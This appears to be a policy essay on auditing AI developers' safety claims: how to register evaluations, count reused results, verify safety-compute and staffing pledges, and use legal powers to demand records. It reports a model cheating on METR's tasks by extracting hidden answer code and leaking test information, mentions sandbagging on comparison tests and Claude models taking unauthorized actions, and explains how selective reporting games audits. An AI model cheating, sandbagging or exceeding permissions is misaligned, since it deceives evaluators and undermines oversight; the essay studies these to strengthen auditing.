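The question came up again after the Hugging Face incident in July. Nolan (2026) reported that the models involved had operated independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition. Those were later models, so their behaviour doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. In August, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and evaluation.

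By September, the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised, in a newer framework published in May, to assign each model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Each tier requires particular safeguards. OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although it had assessed both under its older framework. It again said it was confident in its compliance. Without the tiers, outsiders can't tell which safeguards OpenAI promised for each model, so they can't check whether it deployed them.

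## Verifying which evaluations were run, on which model and when

An evaluation is usually over by the time anyone claims credit for it, so an auditor can't inspect it the way they can inspect a safeguard that is still running. The auditor has only the score and whatever records the evaluator kept, and two tests with the same name can differ in ways that completely change the score.

### What makes one evaluation

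A workable unit is one run of one test on one model, with six fields filled in:

| Field | What the register records | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test set and version | Name, version, and which part of the test | A score on published questions passes for one on secret questions |
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights that gave the answers | An old model's result passes for a new model's |
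| Tools and safeguards | Software around the model, token budget, filters on or off | A change in the set-up looks like a change in the model |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a success, and how graders treat cheating | Regraded answers look like a second test |
| Date | First and last day of the run | A test run after release passes for a pre-release test |
| Evaluator | The organisation that ran the test | The developer and its assessor each claim the same run |

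An evaluation counts as new only if the model produces new answers. If the evaluator changes the checkpoint, the tools or the questions, the model has to answer again, and the register gets a new row. Regrading existing answers adds a second result to the original row. Anthropic's lowered BrowseComp score would therefore be a second result for the February evaluation.

Rerunning an identical test also produces new answers, but the register should list the rerun as a repeat. Otherwise a developer could reach any target number of tests by repeating its cheapest one.

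### Two harnesses and twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing, without instructions. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it each position and passes on its moves. In September 2026, on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the model on the same part of the test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

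The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses long conversations.

The two results differed in reasoning effort as well as harness. Astra scored 62.7% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high". With both harnesses at max effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with both at high effort, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. An auditor also can't assume that more effort means a higher score, because in the Standard harness Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning.

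ARC Prize tested one model on the same games at six effort levels in each of two harnesses, which makes twelve evaluations under the definition above. A developer that had pledged ten evaluations could cite these twelve to claim it had kept its pledge. The auditor should therefore report the number of different test sets alongside the number of evaluations, which here would be one test set and twelve evaluations.

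OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't name the harness. Many people compared that score with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, about eight times Sol's score, but the mismatched comparison made the improvement look almost thirteenfold.

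OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same model weights.

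The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI recommends settings that match how customers use its models. That is also reasonable, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score. For a safety evaluation, the higher score is usually more relevant, because a weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless. A developer could still be tempted to give customers the result from the strong harness and a regulator the result from the weak one. An auditor who has both documents should compare the harnesses before comparing the scores.

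### One run with three results

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

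The result depends on how the evaluator scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, but all three come from the same answers. The figures belong in one row of the register as three results of one evaluation. A developer that listed them separately would be counting one evaluation three times.

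METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with its results for other models. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that estimate's interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success gives a result far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

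METR also believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the register should link to the full prompts. It should also show which version of the model produced each result, because OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

The evaluator field also needs some care, because METR ran the test but OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post about it. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public still shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

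### A newer checkpoint under the same name

A model's public name doesn't identify its weights. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

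The institute later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower.

If the register had no checkpoint field, these results would either seem to contradict each other or be combined into 9 successes in 20 attempts. That 45% success rate would describe neither model. A developer could also unknowingly base a safety claim about the released model on the weaker checkpoint's result.

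The change from 3 to 6 successes doesn't prove that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. If both checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, which makes an improvement more plausible. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the old result might no longer apply, but couldn't say how much the model had changed.

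Results also depend on the token budget. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Each attempt at The Last Ones had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit.

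### When an old result can stand in for a new one

Repeating every test for every checkpoint would be wasteful, and regulators don't require it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act, and says that developers need not repeat earlier assessments of a model if they are still appropriate. The Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

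The Code also lets a developer rely on a different model. The developer doesn't have to hire independent outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for that risk, but it has to justify this in its report to the AI Office. The last column of this table lists what an auditor could ask for.

| What the developer must show | Evidence to ask for |
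|---|---|
| The reference model was on the market before July 2025, when the Code came out, or has passed a full risk assessment | The assessment, if there was one |
| The developer knows enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes for its own models | Test records, and access to the weights for another company's model |
| The new model creates no materially different risk scenario | A list of new tools, products and groups of users |
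| The new model scores no higher on short benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk | New runs of both models in the same harness |
| No known difference between the models would materially raise the risk | A log of every change between the two versions |

The developer also can't use a reference model if there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

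Even when reuse is allowed, the developer has to run the short benchmarks on the new model. Suppose it ran 40 evaluations on its old model, then ran 6 short benchmarks on the new one and relied on the earlier results for the rest. It has run 46 evaluations in total, but if it also counted the 40 old results for the new model, it would report 86. The register can mark the reused results as "carried over".

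METR also relied on an earlier conclusion when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from a model replicating itself. It judged that the new model was such an improvement, with no critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or capabilities. It also measured the new model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. A register would list the time-horizon measurement as a new evaluation and the risk conclusion as carried over from GPT-5.

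### How far to trust reused results

Cost and time are good reasons to reuse evaluation results. ARC Prize's twelve runs on Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, and about $359,000 in total. The European Commission's Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, so a company that releases a slightly changed model every month would hardly finish one round before the next began. If two versions differ only in the tone of their answers, a regulator learns very little from a repeat of a long biology test. Outside evaluators could do more good by spending that time on a risk nobody has tested.

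The argument against reusing earlier evaluation results is that developers can't always tell which changes are small. OpenAI, for example, tripled a score without changing the model's weights. The Code requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, and gives further training, new tools and more computing at the time of use as examples. A developer that makes such a change on purpose must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

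The benchmark condition also can't detect improvement on tasks where the reference model already scores 100%. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so a later model would pass the comparison on those tasks however much more capable it was. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude tests that are too easy, but the auditor should check that the reference model still fails a reasonable share of the questions. The comparison could also give the wrong result if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

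Small increases can also add up. If each version scores one point higher than its predecessor and the developer calls every increase negligible, the tenth version after the original scores ten points higher than the original. The Code is unclear on whether a model that passed with a reduced assessment can become the reference for the next. An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing every version with the last one that had a complete assessment.

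Reusing earlier evaluation results seems justified when the auditor has a list of changes, the short benchmarks leave room for higher scores, and the old checkpoint is still available for comparison. When a dangerous ability, such as carrying out network attacks, is near a limit, a fresh evaluation is worth the money.

### Why ten related tests are worth fewer than ten

Even ten new and genuinely different evaluations can provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Biology tests may take their questions from the same textbooks, for instance, so a gap in one is probably a gap in the others. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

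Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of tests and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent tests divides the variance of one test by *n*, but errors that the tests share don't cancel out. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.8

The ten tests are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind barely helps:

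| Correlation | 10 tests | 100 tests | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes all the tests are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation, but real tests come in groups. Suppose five of the ten share one source of questions and five share another, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between them. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is then about 0.22, which gives 3.3 in the formula. Using the average correlation works if the auditor takes a simple average of equally precise tests, but not if some tests get more weight.

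The right correlation is harder to find. It measures whether two tests tend to be wrong about the same model in the same direction. Correlating their scores across many models does not measure this, because strong models do well on most tests and weak models do badly, so even two excellent tests with unrelated errors would appear highly correlated. Usually the auditor can only estimate the correlation between errors from what the tests share, such as questions, graders, harness or staff, and should give a range instead of one number.

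The formula also applies only to tests meant to answer the same question. A biology test and a cybersecurity test cover different risks, so the regulator needs both, however strongly their results correlate.

### Reports, run logs and spot re-runs

An outsider can't fill in the six fields if the developer doesn't publish the information, and incomplete test protocols were one of the main reasons so few claims in Chaudhury's study were verifiable. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to help. It covers chemical and biological tests first and comes with a three-page template. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. This makes a claim easier to check, but a developer could still complete the template for a test it never ran.

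Under the European Commission's Code, developers must report how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and supply at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. Five samples show what a test looks like, but they can easily miss occasional problems. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts, five samples would have a 41% chance of including an instance of cheating. The auditor would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The auditor should choose the samples, since a developer could otherwise pick five that look good.

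The run log is the best record for the existence test. It should include the hashes of the model, the questions and the harness code, along with the settings, start and end times, tokens used and every answer. The auditor can compare the times and token counts with the logs of the servers that ran the model. A campaign of ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would appear in those server logs as up to a billion tokens.

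The server logs also help the auditor check that the developer reported every run, because a developer could run a test several times and report only the result it likes. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 60%. If the developer runs five campaigns of ten attempts and reports only the lowest result, there is about a one in four chance that it will report three successes or fewer. The reported campaign would be genuine, and its log would look normal. The auditor has to search the server logs for the other four campaigns, and could ask the developer to register each test before starting it.

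An auditor can also rerun a few evaluations chosen at random. The results will rarely match exactly, because models' outputs are partly random. On a test of 500 questions with a true score of 80%, two runs should differ by no more than about 5 percentage points in 95% of cases. With only ten attempts, even a drop from six reported successes to three in the rerun would not show that the report was false.

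Re-running an evaluation requires the original checkpoint, harness and grader. The Code requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, but not the model's weights, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A regulator that may want to re-run old tests should therefore tell developers in advance which checkpoints to keep.

### Running the test inside sealed hardware

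Sometimes neither side will hand over what the other needs. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that nobody can train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. It works as follows:

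1. The enclave starts up, and its hardware signs a statement of exactly which software it is running. Both sides check the statement.
2. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave publishes the record in a log.

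A register could copy three of its six fields from such a record. The hashes identify the checkpoint and the questions, and the test code normally contains the scoring rule. If two claims point to the same record, the auditor has found a duplicate. Customers could also run the model in an enclave and check that the answers come from the version with the published score.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running it in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same number of ordinary processor cores and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper gives the enclave's overhead compared with a GPU as 21.7 times, but by its own prices, that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave.

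Speed is a bigger obstacle for long tests. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202. A single attempt that used 100 million tokens would take about 1.7 years in the enclave and under six days on the GPU. The largest models would be much slower than this small one. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but at the time that technology didn't support several GPUs working together, which large models need.

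Memory limits also forced them to compress the model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed version in the enclave answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, while the uncompressed version on the GPU answered 58.9%. The enclave can sign a record showing that one version came from the other, but they are different checkpoints under the definition used here, so a signed result for one is only a carried-over result for the other.

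Both sides still have to trust the company that made the hardware. They can run the test on hardware from several companies, which makes a false result less likely, but then a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the weights or the questions. The signed record also can't show how many other tests the developer ran elsewhere and didn't report.

Finally, an enclave that releases only an overall score hides the answers that a reviewer would want to read. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by examining what the model did. With only a signed score, the auditor could be certain that the test had produced a result of 270 hours but couldn't see that honest scoring would have given 11.3 hours. The test code could include a cheating detector, or the enclave could let the auditor inspect a random sample of the answers. The developer would have to agree to either option before the test began.

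## Testing pledges of additional safety compute and spending

Companies also promise to give safety more compute, money or staff. Job logs can confirm that safety projects used 120 units of compute, but whether that is "more" depends on how much the company gave safety work before.

### Four choices to make before measuring

The developer and the regulator should agree on four things in writing before anyone measures anything:

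- the baseline, which is the earlier amount they will compare with
- the denominator, which is the total they will use to calculate a share, such as all GPU-hours used in a year
- the category rules, which decide what counts as safety work
- the period in which the work has to take place

A developer that makes these choices after seeing the results can pick whichever combination looks best.

They also need to agree on what counts as an increase. The gross increase is everything the developer added under the heading of safety. The net increase subtracts any safety work the developer ended in the same period. The like-for-like increase is the net increase calculated with the same category rules for both years, so relabelled work doesn't count.

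Suppose a developer used 1,000 units of compute in 2025, including 40 for safety. In 2026 it used 4,000 units and reported 120 for safety, but it had reclassified 50 of those from capability work. It had also ended some older safety projects that used 15 units in 2025.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross increase | 120 − (40 − 15) | 95 units |
| Net increase | 120 − 40 | 80 units (3 times the 2025 amount) |
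| Like-for-like increase | (120 − 50) − 40 | 30 units (1.75 times the 2025 amount) |
| Reported share | 40 ÷ 1,000, then 120 ÷ 4,000 | From 4% to 3% |
| Like-for-like share | 40 ÷ 1,000, then 70 ÷ 4,000 | From 4% to 1.75% |

If a developer triples its safety compute while its total compute quadruples, it can accurately announce the tripling even though safety's share of the total has fallen by a quarter.

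The like-for-like figures apply the old category rules to both years. An auditor could also apply the new rules to both, but would then need to know how much compute the reclassified work used in 2025. If that work used 10 units, safety compute rose from 50 to 120, a factor of 2.4. If it used 50, safety compute rose from 90 to 120, a factor of about 1.3. Either set of rules is fair as long as the developer uses the same set for both years.

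### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-known pledge of safety compute left most of these choices open. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The denominator was the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the announcement gave no amount. "Secured" could include only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had ordered.

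It was also unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the new team might count. Some of the new team's staff came from an existing alignment team. OpenAI described the new work as additional to its efforts to make current models safer, but did not say how much compute the existing alignment team had been using.

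The pledge's timing also caused confusion. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, running 20% of them for four years would supply about 700 million GPU-hours, while running 5% would supply about 175 million.

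Because the pledge referred to a fixed stock of compute, its share of OpenAI's computing would shrink as the company grew. If that stock were 100,000 chips, the pledged 20% would be 20,000. If the fleet later grew to a million chips, OpenAI could keep its promise with the same 20,000, or 2% of the total. Someone who remembered the pledge as "a fifth of its computing power", the wording Tech Brew used in 2026, would expect 200,000.

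### What happened to the 20%

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the 20% OpenAI promised. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. One source disagreed with the others about when the problems began.

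OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, who had complained of "struggling for compute". They wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating our safety work", but the passages Kahn quotes don't address the 20%. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Their later work might still count toward the pledge, but an auditor would find it harder to separate from other research.

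In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If that figure refers to the fleet at the time, and the fleet had doubled since July 2023, then 2% of it would equal 4% of the original stock, still far below the pledged 20%. Older chips also supply less computing power. If the team's chips were a third as fast as the rest, 2% of the chips would supply only about 0.7% of the computing power.

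OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own account of the compute it delivered. The four years don't end until July 2027, so it could argue that most of the compute was due later. The reports are strong evidence that the Superalignment team didn't get what people reasonably expected, but settling whether OpenAI has kept the pledge as worded would require its allocation records.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour took roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. This 20% has a different denominator from the 2023 figure. At that rate, a developer with 4,000 units of compute that monitored 500 units of inference would use 100 units for monitoring, or 2.5% of its total.

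The same post announced that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. A pause can raise safety's share of compute without any more safety work. If the developer in the worked example stopped 1,000 units of capability work, its 120 units of safety compute would rise from 3% of 4,000 units to 4% of 3,000, the same share as in 2025. Using available compute as the denominator, instead of compute in use, would prevent a pause from raising the share.

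### Pledges of money

Pledges of money need the same details. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the foundation had already committed $25 billion to similar causes without giving a time frame. That commitment would be $5 billion a year if spread over five years, but $1 billion a year over 25. If the new grants are a first instalment of the $25 billion, adding the two pledges to get $26 billion would count $1 billion twice.

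The baseline is easier to find because the nonprofit files public tax returns. It gave out $7.6 million in 2024, so $1 billion in a year would be about 130 times as much. However, the grants cover health research, jobs and mental health, among other things, so a regulator shouldn't count them all as spending on AI safety.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

The hardest part of a safety pledge is often deciding which work counts as safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several examples, including a freeze of about a month, in April 2026, on changes to the company's reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Fixing them is safety work, because Anthropic has evidence that models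 which learn to cheat in training can behave dangerously elsewhere, but a company that cared only about performance would also want to fix broken tasks.

Anthropic had also discarded three days of training in February, after seeing signs of cheating, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A developer in that position could record the repeated training under safety or under ordinary product development, but not in full under both. Nothing suggests that Anthropic counted it twice.

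Test scores can't establish whether a project is safety or capability work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The paper combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each model, then measured how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Across chat models, the correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment, compared with an average of about 0.68 among the capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its "alignment" score rise and describe the extra training as safety work.

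Those models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that capability correlated at 0.60 with success at tasks, but at −0.44 and 0.08 with two safety outcomes. With only about 20 models, even the −0.44 is barely distinguishable from zero. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that the top-scoring models varied more across safety benchmarks with the same label than across capability benchmarks. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept such as safety may have many parts. But this variation means that a developer can't justify a whole category of spending with one improved score.

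*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concluded that training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability much more than general improvements would predict. An auditor could therefore check whether a new model is safer than others of similar capability. If it is, that would be evidence that the safety project worked, but it wouldn't show how many GPU-hours the project used. The auditor also can't infer the improvement in safety from the amount of compute alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the use of compute for safety, but cautions that fitting the model to its target does not validate its assumptions about the returns.

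Developers could classify compute better by recording each project's purpose before it starts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed itemised reports for its threshold exemption, with an auditable justification for any activity that a developer says only reduces risk. A safety pledge could use the same reports, with a separate category for mixed work. The developer in the worked example would then report 70 units of safety work and 50 of mixed work, assuming the reclassified projects served both purposes. It would have to use the same categories in its budget, its pledge and its reports to regulators. Otherwise it could count a project as safety work under the pledge but describe it to investors as capability work.

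### What counts as new when staff move

Moving existing staff can provide additional effort without new hires. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also said that some researchers had moved from training models to safeguards and security, and that product teams had paused work on most new features.

The announcement followed the unauthorised actions by Claude models that Anthropic had disclosed that summer. Anthropic's post places the transfer in an effort that began in early April, before the July incidents, and Fortune (2026) also gave April as the start. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the transfer as something the company was doing at the time. A regulator who credited the transfer as a response to those incidents would be counting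 a pre-existing measure.

The transfer was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. If all 150 engineers moved for three months, they did 450 person-months of work, equal to 37.5 people working for a full year. Reporting "150 additional security staff" for 2026 would overstate the added labor by a factor of four.

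Anthropic's transfer of 150 staff added to its work on security, reliability and privacy, but didn't necessarily increase the number of people it employed. Anthropic disclosed that the transfer was temporary and didn't present it as 150 new jobs. Reliability can also mean keeping a product online, which many safety pledges wouldn't cover. To check a pledge of additional staff, an auditor would need the start and end dates of the transfer, the percentage of time each person spent on safety, and the number of safety staff beforehand. Payroll records could also show whether the company hired people to replace those who moved.

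### The dispute over "new and additional" climate finance

Governments have argued over a similar promise for decades. The 1992 UN climate convention requires richer countries to provide "new and additional" money to help developing countries deal with climate change, but doesn't define the phrase. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, rich countries promised new and additional resources approaching $30 billion for 2010–2012, again without an agreed baseline. Governments have since interpreted "new and additional" in different ways.

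Suppose a country with a national income of $2 trillion increases its climate aid from $1 billion to $3 billion a year, while its total foreign aid rises from $10 billion to $11 billion. It could report any of these amounts:

| What counts as "new and additional" | Amount |
|---|---|
| All climate aid approved this year | $3 billion |
| Climate aid above last year's level | $2 billion |
| Climate aid matched by growth in total aid | $1 billion |
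| Aid above the UN target of 0.7% of national income | $0 |

An auditor could trace every payment to a real project and still not know which figure was right, because the disagreement is about the baseline. The third row also shows that $1 billion of the increase came from other kinds of aid, such as health or education. A developer could similarly increase its alignment research by cutting its tests for biological risks. A pledge of additional safety compute should therefore set a baseline for all safety work as well as for the particular project.

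### What would have happened anyway

As with carbon credits, even a clear baseline doesn't establish that pledged compute or spending is additional, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the pledge. A developer can claim that it would otherwise have spent nothing, and a critic can claim that the developer had already planned the whole increase.

The practical alternative is to measure from a fixed reference year. An auditor can check how much safety compute a developer used in 2025, but not how much it would have used in 2026 without the pledge. However, measuring from a fixed year also counts growth that would have happened anyway. The developer in the worked example used four times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, so keeping safety at 4% of the total would have raised safety compute from 40 to 160 units. A pledge to triple safety compute would have required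 only 120 units, so the developer could have met it with no change in priorities.

Budgets written before the pledge can give some evidence of what the developer would have done without it. If the company had already planned 60 units of safety work for 2026 under the old category rules and used 70, the pledge may have added 10 units instead of 30. But plans change quickly in a fast-growing company, and a developer that expects an audit could set a low budget on purpose.

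The best way to judge whether a developer kept its pledge is probably to compare against a fixed reference year, with old budgets as supporting evidence. The pledge should set both a minimum amount and a minimum share, because growth makes the minimum amount easier to meet and a pause in other work makes the minimum share easier to meet. For example, the developer could have promised safety work at least 160 units and at least 4% of its available compute in 2026, using the 2025 category rules. It would have missed both targets, because safety work got 70 units, or 1.75% if the developer's 4,000 units were all the compute it had available.

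## Legal powers to demand records and the independence of auditors

OpenAI's allocation records could show whether it has kept its 20% promise, but nobody outside the company appears to have a legal right to see them for that purpose, because the promise was voluntary. Regulators have stronger powers over reports that a law requires. Legislators designed those powers mainly to find dangerous models, so the powers are poorly suited to detecting some kinds of double counting.

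### What each regime requires

Three laws and one voluntary agreement matter most for the largest developers:

| Regime | What developers report | Who can see the records | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute and evaluations, plus a notification above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission's AI Office, on request | Not compulsory, but the Commission can test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
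| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents | The state's emergency office gets incident reports and risk summaries | Not compulsory, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety protocols, and incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not compulsory | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
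| White House accord | No fixed report | The evaluator, on terms the company agrees | Promised | None |

The European Commission has the widest powers. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify it when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include job logs. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access can include source code.

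Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuse access to a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% would be only €3 million.

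Article 91 covers requests to the model's provider, so the Commission would apparently have to get cloud invoices through the developer, although the cloud company's own copies would be better evidence.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta described 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control", though these are still allegations.

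NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluations. Illinois' SB 315 calls for annual independent audits, but only from 2028. Whether those audits find double counting will depend on their scope, because an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its safety framework has no reason to add up GPU-hours.

Two California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and certification would help developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would be a useful addition, because developers might otherwise look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so anyone relying on either should check its current text and whether it became law.

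Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to NPR, they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices.

### How these rules apply to double counting

None of these regimes appears to mention double counting. SB 53's compute figure, like the EU's cumulative one, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so it does address reused models. But neither rule stops a developer from counting a base model twice in a company-wide total.

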